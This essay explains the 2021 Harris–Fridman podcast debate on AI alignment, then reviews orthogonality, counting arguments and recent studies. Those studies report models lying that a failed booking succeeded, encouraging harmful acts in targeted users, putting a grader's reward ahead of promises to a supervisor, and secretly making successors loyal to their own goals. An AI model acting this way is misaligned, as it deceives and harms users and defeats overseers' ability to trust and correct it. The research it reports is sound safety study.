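# Sam Harris and Lex Fridman on whether AI built alongside humans will be humane

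## What Harris and Fridman said

Value alignment means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goals fit what people want and what is good for them, and misalignment means that they don't. The subject matters most for superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, because people might be unable to correct one that went wrong. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Part of the disagreement is about whether machines will come to share human values as people build, train and work beside them.

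Sam Harris and Lex Fridman argued about whether AI built alongside humans will be humane in episode 185 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Sam Harris*, released on 20 May 2021. Harris is an American neuroscientist, philosopher and author who hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. Fridman is an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, better known for his long interviews. The episode lasts more than three hours, including nearly an hour on free will. They discuss AI for about twenty minutes, from 2:16:27 to 2:37:10 on the podcast's chapter list. The conversation is full of false starts and the transcript has no speaker labels, but in this part it is usually clear who is talking.

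### Harris's three assumptions

Fridman opened by grouping Harris with Elon Musk as someone who thinks building AI is like summoning a demon. Harris answered "potentially", and said three assumptions led him to that view. He called them parsimonious and granted that any of them could be wrong, but he thought the evidence on balance supported them.

Harris began with substrate independence, the idea that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on. He said there is "nothing magical about having a computer made of meat", and that anyone building intelligent machines has to believe this. He then assumed that progress will continue. It can continue at any rate and need not follow Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Finally, he assumed that some ways of building superhuman machines are incompatible with a happy coexistence between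 the machines and people.

Harris argued that continued progress would take AI beyond human level, and he called human-level AI a mirage. His phone already beats him at arithmetic, and nobody building a new system would weaken its arithmetic to match his. So a machine that catches up with people in the abilities it used to lack will already be far ahead of them in others. He did not claim that anyone will reproduce everything a person can do. Builders may leave some abilities out, but he expected them to pursue the ones they care about, including scientific insight, new technology and anything else that brings power. This is slightly less than superintelligence as defined above, but it is enough for his argument, because a machine that beats everyone at science and strategy would still be hard to overrule even if it lacked other human abilities.

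Little of this is controversial, and Fridman said he agreed with most of it. The assumption about coexistence is especially modest, since one dangerous design is enough to make it true. Harris did not need, at this point, the much stronger claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

But an assumption that modest is no reason for alarm either. The alarm comes from Harris's further guess that there are probably more ways to build AI badly than to build it perfectly. That is weaker evidence of a bad outcome than it sounds. A three-digit suitcase lock has 999 wrong combinations and one right one, but its owner opens it easily because she knows the right one. The number of bad designs matters only to the extent that builders choose blindly, and Fridman went on to argue that they won't. Comparing "badly"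 with "perfectly" also leaves out everything in between, including designs that are imperfect but work well enough, as most bridges do.

Harris replied, in effect, that a bridge can't outwit its engineers. For him, being more intelligent means being more competent. He brought up the obvious safeguards himself (an off switch, or some tether that keeps the machines as slaves forever) and said that people who rely on them have failed to imagine what greater intelligence involves. Such a machine would be autonomous in all kinds of ways, because its makers would have had to build it that way. He said we "just can't find ourselves in a negotiation" with it. He seems to have meant that people must avoid this situation at all costs, because once they have to bargain with the machine, they can no longer make it comply.

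In Harris's account, builders must therefore find ways of designing these machines that keep them "perpetually amenable" to being told that this is not what anyone meant, and to stopping. He returned to the word "perpetually" later, when he compared people to birds, which cannot foresee what humans will do to them or why. That is a very high standard, and ten years of good behaviour would not meet it.

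As an example of what might make AI humane, Harris gave what he called a cartoon version of a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for tying a machine's goals to human wellbeing. The proposal concerns the machine's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes. The machine acts to get the highest score it can. In Harris's version, the score depends on people's own estimate of what would improve their lives. He called this estimate the machine's master reward. "Reward" is a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening behaviour that earns a high score. However intelligent the machine became, its only goal would be to improve people's lives by their own standards.

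Harris wanted people's views of what is good for them to stay open to change. He said people miss much of what is good for them, and if a machine could tell them, they would presumably want to hear it and would change their minds in conversation with it. He did not say whose view should count when people disagree, though he came close to the question later when he discussed a self-driving car whose programming suits some people's values and offends other people's.

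Harris thought a good outcome was possible, but that somebody has to find it deliberately among many designs that fail, and that a mistake may be impossible to reverse. Fridman answered that people will find a good design mostly through the ordinary work of making AI useful.

### Fridman's reply

Fridman put his disagreement as one about odds. Nobody knows, he said, but he believed that the likelier paths are good ones. His reasons came out piecemeal over the rest of the segment, between Harris's objections. Put in order, they are these:

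1. AI systems that succeed will be "deeply integrated with human society". To become superintelligent, AI has to pass through what he called the funnel of society.
2. To succeed there, AI has to be aligned with people in the way that people are aligned with each other. That means imperfectly, since Fridman does not think perfect alignment exists.
3. The change will take decades. It will not happen overnight.
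4. Humans will probably supervise AI until it becomes superintelligent.
5. Smart people and kind people outnumber the evil ones, and the foolish ones who know how to program.

The central claim, which this report calls the integration argument, is that AI must work closely with people to succeed, and so will be aligned with them. The points about decades, supervision and decent people are separate, and concern how long people will have to catch mistakes and what sort of people will be catching them. Someone could accept these points and reject the integration argument, or the reverse.

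Harris was not sure at first what Fridman meant by "integrated" and asked whether he had in mind brain implants like those made by Musk's company Neuralink. Fridman allowed that as a possibility but was thinking of the more ordinary case of machines and people doing the same job side by side. He said that chess is thinking detached from human society and that a program can master it alone, but that to have a large effect on the physical world, it would have to work around other people.

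His main example was military. The United States and China are both working on autonomous weapons, which he said worried him a great deal. But he said that before such systems are trusted to make strategic decisions, they will have to work alongside the people who make them now. He said safety switches will accumulate as the systems develop, because in the end the systems "have to convince humans that this is safer than humans".

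This is an odd example to support the integration argument. If everything goes as Fridman describes and a general staff comes to trust its autonomous weapons completely, the weapons will fit what that general staff wants but not what the people on the other side want, and working closely with one army would not change that. At most, integration aligns a system with whoever it works for.

Harris and Fridman also used "aligned" differently. Harris meant that a machine's goals are tied to human wellbeing. Fridman meant something more like citizenship, in which AI systems will take part in what he called the "game theoretic dance of human society". Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheated customers would go elsewhere is aligned with them in Fridman's sense, whether or not he wishes them well. Most of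 the time the difference hardly matters to the customers, and Fridman could fairly say that human societies run on this kind of alignment and get by. Harris worries about cases where the customers have nowhere else to go, so the shopkeeper no longer has that reason to be honest.

Fridman did not deny that an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in what AI can do, was coming, but he thought it would be spread over decades. His reason was that people underrate themselves. Human beings are intelligent "in ways we don't understand", he said, listing common sense, reasoning about the world, and consciousness. He thought a machine would need a lot of this before it counted as superintelligent. Harris answered with AlphaZero, the game-playing program that surpassed every human and every earlier program at chess within a day, and asked why other kinds of thinking should be different.

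Fridman also conceded that there could be a point beyond which people are like birds to the machines, though he thought a lot has to happen first. His remark about supervision also applied only to the time before AI becomes superintelligent. Most of what he said is about that period, while most of what Harris said is about the period after it, so much of the time they were not contradicting each other. Fridman's optimism would cover Harris's case only if the alignment that AI systems acquire while they need people lasted after they stopped needing them, and neither man argued for or against that.

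Fridman's confidence varied from point to point. He first said that there is "always going to be" human supervision, then took back the "always" and said only that supervision was much more likely. He introduced his claim about smart and kind people as a theory, then called it a hope, then a sense. The claim is probably true as a head count, but whether that settles anything depends on how much damage a few people can do. Fridman had just said that he was terrified of people using machine learning to engineer viruses, and a few people would be enough to do that. Harris added a group that the count leaves out, people who are smart and well-meaning but also reckless, and finished by saying that human wisdom does not seem to be growing as fast as human power. Fridman then moved on to the psychologist Jordan Peterson without resolving the disagreement.

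In this segment, Fridman predicted that AI will be aligned, imperfectly, and that things will mostly turn out well. "Humane" is a somewhat generous summary of his view, since he never said that the machines will be kind and the only kind beings he mentioned were people. He also granted that a lot of trajectories would destroy human civilization, and claimed only that "it's more likely that we'll take trajectories that don't". That is compatible with Harris's rider, because most of the possible paths could be bad and the likely ones still good, as with the suitcase lock.

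### What each man has said since

Harris has kept making his case on his own podcast, Making Sense. In *Countdown to Superintelligence*, Harris (2025) talked with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, about the alignment problem and language models' ability to deceive people deliberately. He made his case more fully on 10 April 2026 in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (Making Sense, 2026), with Tristan Harris as his guest. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. Sam Harris described himself as "just a consumer of the news on some level" when it comes to AI. He thinks philosophical reasoning was enough, about a decade ago, to reach the right conclusions.

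In the transcript of that episode, Making Sense (2026), Harris returned to the assumption about substrate independence in nearly its old form. He said that once you see that intelligence does not depend on its material, you should expect deception, manipulation and unforeseeable instrumental goals, meaning goals that a system adopts because they help it reach some other goal. This is a much bigger claim than the one he made in 2021, when he said only that some designs would be bad for people. Expecting deception from intelligence as such is closer to the orthogonality thesis and the arguments that usually go with it than to anything he needed in the conversation with Fridman.

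Harris also made an argument from speed. Even a mind only as smart as its makers, he said, would have the equivalent of two weeks to decide on each sentence in a conversation if it ran a million times faster. That figure is correct for a pause of a little over one second. He repeated his point about negotiation, this time giving an explicit reason, which was that people could find themselves bargaining with something more powerful than they are and be unable to take the power back. He said he still could not understand the minds of people who worry about none of this.

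In the autumn of 2026 Harris returned to the subject every few weeks. The Making Sense feed lists a conversation on 24 September with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, titled "A Coin Toss for the Future", about misalignment and losing control of AI. It also lists one on 20 October with the journalist Kevin Roose about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The odds of an AI takeover came up again on 19 November.

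In June 2025, Fridman discussed p(doom) with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he defined it as the probability that AGI, and then the superintelligence that follows it, might destroy all of human civilization, and he put his own estimate at about 10%. This is consistent with his 2021 statement that other trajectories were more likely, though a listener to that earlier episode might not have expected so high a number from an optimist. The other 90% includes every future in which civilization survives but AI serves people badly, so his estimate is not a forecast that AI will be aligned.

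After a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off a public panic in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or "sometimes far higher". Fridman's estimate is at the low end of that range.

Fridman told Pichai that the figure should be compared with the probability of doom *without* AI. People have other ways to destroy themselves, and he thought it very possible that AI would help them become "smarter, kinder to each other, more efficient", and would ease the shortages that often lead to war. This is the closest he comes to describing a humane future, and here too the kindness is between people. The comparison is a fair one to ask for, but he gave only one of the two probabilities. If AI brings a 10% risk of its own, building it makes civilization safer only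 if the risk without it is above 10%, and the more the old dangers remain, the higher that risk must be. He did not say whether he thinks the risk without AI is that high.

Pichai answered that high risk is partly self-correcting, because if p(doom) is really high, all of humanity will at some point unite to lower it. Fridman agreed that people come together as a threat becomes more concrete. In 2021, before their conversation turned to AI, he had asked Sam Harris whether agreement grows with the size of the threat. Harris thought it might for an asteroid that everyone could see coming. He doubted it would for slower threats, citing Americans' failure over the previous year to agree on basic facts about COVID-19. In April 2026, he described AI as another threat unlikely to unite people. He told Tristan Harris that people hear the warnings and find them entertaining, because there is something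 fun about the thought of being killed by robots, whereas nobody feels that way about radioactive waste.

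## Does greater competence bring human values with it?

Harris's case depends on the idea that a machine could outdo people at science and strategy without coming to share their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the "orthogonality thesis". It is the usual answer to a common first reaction, that such a clever machine would also have good values.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This claim is hard to deny on that definition, since skill at finding means is useful for any end. A system could plan brilliantly and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed a few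 exceptions. For instance, a very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Harris needs only the much weaker claim that competence does not *guarantee* shared values. That claim would still hold if a superintelligence could not have counting sand as its goal, as long as it could have some other unwelcome goal.

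Neither claim establishes how likely a competent machine with bad values is. Bostrom noted in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for defending the claim about possibility and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. That criticism is fair to apply to what Harris said in April 2026, when he expected intelligence itself to lead to deception, but it mostly doesn't apply to what he said in 2021, when he kept his guess about likelihood separate from the claim about possibility.

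Knowing what people value is different from being moved by it. A machine that is good at predicting people will know a great deal about their values, because what people will pay for or resist depends on them. But this knowledge doesn't necessarily make anyone kinder. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Harris said that birds are always in danger of people discovering something they care about more than birds. A developer may drain a marsh despite having a thorough report on which species nest there and what they need.

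Bostrom connected this to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot make anyone act without some desire, but he didn't want to depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

### Would a superintelligence think better of its goals?

People sometimes change their goals by thinking about them, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon based an objection to the standard argument for AI risk on this in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They wrote out the argument as two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accepted both premises but thought that each used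 "intelligence" in a different sense. In the first it means general intelligence, which is the human kind and more of it, while in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal the machine was given. If so, the premises are about different machines, and no conclusion follows from combining them.

Their example was a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Today's game-playing programs are harmless because they have no information about anything outside the game. A dangerous one would have to recognize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But a system that can think about such things, they argued, could presumably also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. They saw no reason why its thinking would stop after it became dangerous but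 before it became decent.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He granted that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, and asked what standard it would judge them by. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only criterion for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. This reasoning requires only instrumental intelligence, so Häggström thought instrumental intelligence was enough for both premises.

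The reply rebuts the claim that reflection must lead to decency. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it assumes a machine that has one clear final goal and knows it. Häggström himself suggested that people are flexible about their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. A machine that came out of training similarly confused might revise its goals much as people do, and the result would depend on which of its inclinations guided the changes.

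Häggström also admitted that his reasoning fails if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and that compels those who discover it to follow it. He was sceptical of that combination, and noted that an objective morality might not favour keeping humans around. This matters more for Harris than for most people who worry about AI, because his book *The Moral Landscape* argues that moral questions have right answers. Harris can believe that and still fear AI if a machine could know what is right without being motivated to do it.

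Müller and Cannon allowed that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so their conclusion was milder than "AI is safe". Harris could accept it without changing much of his position.

### Counting the bad designs

So a competent machine with bad values is possible. To argue that one is also likely, Harris guessed that there are more ways to build AI badly than to build it perfectly. This is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Most of the dispute is over whether such a reason exists.

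Suppose that 1,000 value systems would fit a machine's training equally well, and that 10 of them are good. If all of them are equally likely, the chance of getting a good one is 1%. Now keep the same 1,000 systems, but suppose that something about training makes each good one 100 times as likely as each bad one. The good ones then have a total weight of 10 × 100 = 1,000, against 990 for the bad ones, so the chance of getting a good one is 1,000 ÷ 1,990, or about 50%. At 1,000 to 1 it is 91%, and at 10,000 to 1 it is 99%. If instead each bad system is ten times as likely as each good one, the chance is 0.1%.

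In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) parodied the argument that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that pretend to share people's aims while pursuing their own, because so many different goals could lead a system to scheme. They applied the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. It was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of rules that get those 992 sums right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules give wrong answers to the other sums. The network still learned to add pairs it had not been trained on, although by the counting argument it should only have memorised its examples.

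Networks can also learn the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks often lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely unless there is a reason not to. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If someone sorted the 1,000 value systems into two groups, good and bad, and treated the groups as equally likely, they would give good values a 50% chance without knowing anything about training.

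This leaves Harris's guess with very little force on its own. But Belrose and Pope also put the chance that AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support a number that low, because it removes a bad reason to expect schemers without giving a good reason to rule them out. Belrose and Pope's positive case is itself a claim about training, namely that networks pick up the patterns of behaviour in their training data.

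Commenters on the essay replied that a sensible count weights each goal by how strongly training favours it, and that a weighted count can still give a worrying result. One added that almost any goal is compatible with good marks in training, because a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal. The comparison with sums fails here, because a network that has only memorised its sums will get the first new one wrong, while a capable schemer might still answer new questions correctly.

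Another comment brought up a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The fix was easy partly because anyone watching could see what had gone wrong. In 2021, Harris imagined a less visible failure, in which a self-driving car prefers to hit people of one race because of an accident of training that its engineers know nothing about.

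### What training favours

Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. Language models have made that look doubtful, because they first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is full of people's values. Fridman didn't use this argument in 2021, though it would have helped him.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's training text matters. They compared four language models of the same design that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such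 as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it more than 4,000 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario the model designs its own successor, and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

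| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would produce the misaligned action half the time, so training on ordinary text left the first model only slightly inclined towards the better action. Training on good examples made a large difference, which lasted after both models received identical further training as assistants. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

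Ability doesn't explain the gap. On seven standard tests, models trained on the good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average than the model trained on ordinary text. Systems of about equal competence therefore made very different choices, which comes close to directly demonstrating the weak claim Harris needs for small models answering multiple-choice questions.

The result also supports Fridman's view, because the models took on dispositions from the text they were trained on. But models trained on what people ordinarily write about AI turned out worse than models trained on almost nothing about it. The improvement came from billions of words that other AI systems wrote for the purpose. That looks more like Harris's deliberate search for a good design than like values picked up through contact.

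Training can also undo good dispositions. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training an otherwise well-behaved model on narrowly unsafe material, such as insecure computer code, can make it broadly misaligned, which they called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples didn't protect a model against this. They also didn't try the heavy reinforcement learning now used to train leading models.

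In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affected OpenAI's model o3. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned AI. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or only what earned reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two look the same from outside as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers made the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions.

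Researchers took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that aimed to increase ability and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The others learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

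The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The grader's supposed preference therefore made a difference of 16 points early in the run and 78 points later. The documents always gave the leadership the opposite preference, so a model following the leadership's preference would have broken its promise more often when the grader was said to reward honesty. The late version also followed the grader more on trivial points of coding style, though the size of the change varied between tests.

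This is better evidence for Harris than any count. As OpenAI trained the model to be more capable, the model increasingly put its grader ahead of the people it was supposed to serve. The result doesn't show that competence was the cause, because ability and the amount of reinforcement learning rose together. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

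*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple account of how a trait can spread in training when nobody is rewarding it. In its toy simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits still became more common if they tended to accompany good actions, and rarer if they tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. If real training works like this, honesty and cheating will each spread where they tend to score well.

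Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. Variety may be one such pressure, since *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reason about what earns reward and act on that. In the toy mathematical model behind this hypothesis, enough variety lets such reward-seeking take over even when it starts out rare. If the same is true of real systems, later training could outweigh the good start that Tice and colleagues gave their model.

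Developers can counteract this tendency. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This doesn't show why they behave better. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees how to rig a programming test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and refrains. The model does what its makers intended, but its reason for doing so would disappear if it expected to go undetected.

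Harris is right that greater competence does not bring human values with it. In these experiments, a model's values depended on what it read and what its training rewarded, and greater ability did not improve them. Greater ability may even make matters worse, since Højmark and colleagues expect models that better understand their situation to work out more easily what a grader wants. This weakens Fridman's position less than it might seem, because he said that machines become humane by working among people, rather than by becoming competent, and the people who use and correct a system can be part of its training. But he also said that good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, which would require training to favour good values heavily. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, training did so only after they had arranged for it to.

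## Does success with people require caring about them?

The people who use an AI system can now help train it. Companies collect people's ratings of answers, or choices between them, and use this human feedback as the score in reinforcement learning. Fridman didn't mention this to Harris in 2021, but it is the most direct way for contact with people to shape a machine's behavior. This training rewards a system for winning approval. The integration argument depends on the assumption that a system which keeps winning approval will end up aligned with the people who give it.

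### Selection by customers

The argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on the machine's character. A company whose assistant ruins its users' work will lose them to a competitor. Hospitals will stop buying a system that injures patients, and regulators can ban it. Each failure gives developers something to fix, and after enough rounds the systems still on the market are the ones people want to keep. People turned wolves into dogs in roughly this way, without needing a theory of what the animals valued.

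In Huberman Lab's *Dr. Lex Fridman*, a 2021 interview with the Stanford neurobiologist Andrew Huberman, Fridman described how Tesla improves its cars' driving. Tesla releases cars that drive fairly well and collects the cases they get wrong. People label what happened, engineers retrain the system, and Tesla releases the next version. This works partly because a driving mistake is usually easy to recognise. If a car mounts the pavement, its owner and its maker will agree that something went wrong.

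Fridman dreamed of a robot in every home, more like a family member than a dishwasher. Most of all, it would need to remember time spent with its owner, which machine learning could not yet make possible. He said that a heartbroken owner would become very attached even to a refrigerator if it remembered the nights they stood there eating ice cream. He also wanted companions that could say no, have goals of their own, and even leave.

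Fridman thought the same technology could repair social networks. Each person would have an AI representative that chose what to show them to support their long-term growth rather than to increase engagement, the time and attention they give the product. People would own their data and could delete all of it and leave at any time. Fridman compared this to marriage and said that "the ability to leave is what enables love". He also thought this approach was good business, because heavy users of Twitter had begun to notice that they didn't always feel good at the end of the week. He admitted that others expected engagement to win every time.

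Fridman's representative resembles the proposal Harris took from Russell, because it would also follow the user's own idea of a better life. But Harris wanted a deliberate search for such a design, whereas Fridman expected customers to reward it.

Judging success by users' own views respects their freedom, but it also gives the system little reason to correct them when they don't want to be corrected. Fridman himself gave the example of a man who believes that the Earth is flat, and is happy and a good father. Fridman thought the man should get as much flat-earth material as possible, with some good counterarguments if he has told the system that he likes a challenge.

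### Love and chess

Near the end of episode 185 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked whether people would ever build robots they could love and that would love them back. Harris was sure people would build robots that *seem* to love them. He had just defined love as a deep commitment to the loved one's wellbeing, and a robot could display love without that commitment. His example was the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, who seemed to love a man "until she got out of the box".

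Harris imagined a robot that can produce any facial expression on cue. Machines would then outdo humans at deceiving people as they do at chess, where no human will ever again beat the best program. A machine that can seem to feel anything, and is smarter than the person it is with, would be what he called the "asymptote" of manipulation, able to get as much out of people as any manipulator could. He guessed that robots would have such faces in 2070, but people have since grown attached to chatbots through text alone.

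Fridman doubted that love is like chess, noting that hardly anyone plays against AlphaZero because people prefer to play each other. Harris did not dispute that preference, but said he was talking about manipulation. Fridman's observation supports his case only if people would tire of a manipulative companion as they tire of an unbeatable opponent. They might not, because unlike a losing chess player, someone being skilfully manipulated may think the interaction is going well.

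Fridman had seen for himself how easily machines win sympathy, and it fascinated him. He told Huberman that he had made some of his robot vacuum cleaners scream in pain when someone kicked them, and that they had felt human to him almost immediately. Yet when Huberman asked about robots that control their owners while letting the owners believe they are in charge, Fridman described this as a dance of "push and pull" and said that autonomous weapons were much more dangerous.

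He sounded more worried three years later. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he told Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, that he was "much more concerned about social engineering" than about AI taking over robots, because the easiest way for an AI to do something in the physical world is to get humans to do it. He also suggested that most bad futures would not involve extinction but would be more like *Brave New World*, with people like squirrels that someone keeps happy with dopamine. People kept happy this way would rate the AI highly whether or not it cared about them.

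### What approval rewards

Customers and raters select for what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. The owner of Fridman's refrigerator will be grateful for ice cream at midnight, but a month later he might wish it had suggested going to bed. If the maker trains the refrigerator on ratings given at midnight, it will keep offering ice cream, even if nobody at the company wishes him harm.

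AlphaZero mastered chess by playing itself. Learning to please people is harder to automate, but researchers can now train one language model to please users simulated by another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users talked to it and gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

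In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the tool it used to book tickets failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political opinions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

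Most people don't want a therapist to recommend drugs, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful answers. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. It gets more approval this way than by treating everyone the same. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of a decent reply and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that is decent to everyone gets 98 thumbs up, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that tells the users apart gets 100, so the good judgement of the 98 doesn't protect the other two.

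Developers can also miss the problem when they test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or against their interests. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training raised test scores but did little to improve behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking task, the model stopped lying about its success and learned to talk customers out of the trip.

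Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this reveals little about motive, but a developer who searched the reasoning for signs of caring would have found many.

No real users took part, and nobody knows how many would reward such replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some indication, using ratings of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or undermining their judgement got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But users rated whole conversations, and they might have liked a better answer even more.

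Fridman's companion would make it easier to target a person's weaknesses. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answers, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that most raters share. A companion with a record of years of its owner's late nights would be able to identify that person's particular weaknesses.

### Competition and flattery

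Fridman expected the better product to win in the market. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated a market with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated readers compared pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the messages most readers preferred. The results below come from a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, then checked the messages for problems.

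| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

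The problems became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The increases are smaller than El and Zou's abstract makes them sound. The 188.6% rise it reports in Qwen's disinformation is correct, but amounts to about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of the training, and its election figures come from two different models. Pairing the figures correctly doesn't change the general picture much.

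After the training shown in the table, the models won only 50.5% to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Qwen's sales pitches were at the bottom of that range, so they became more misleading for almost no gain. When real people compared Llama's product descriptions, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. The training therefore worked on humans too, although this doesn't show that the false claims attracted them.

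The simulated customers also never received the goods. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. A real buyer could find out, return the case and leave a bad review, which is the kind of correction Fridman's argument relies on. This works less well for news, because a reader who is misled has no product to return. One post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the source was at least 78.

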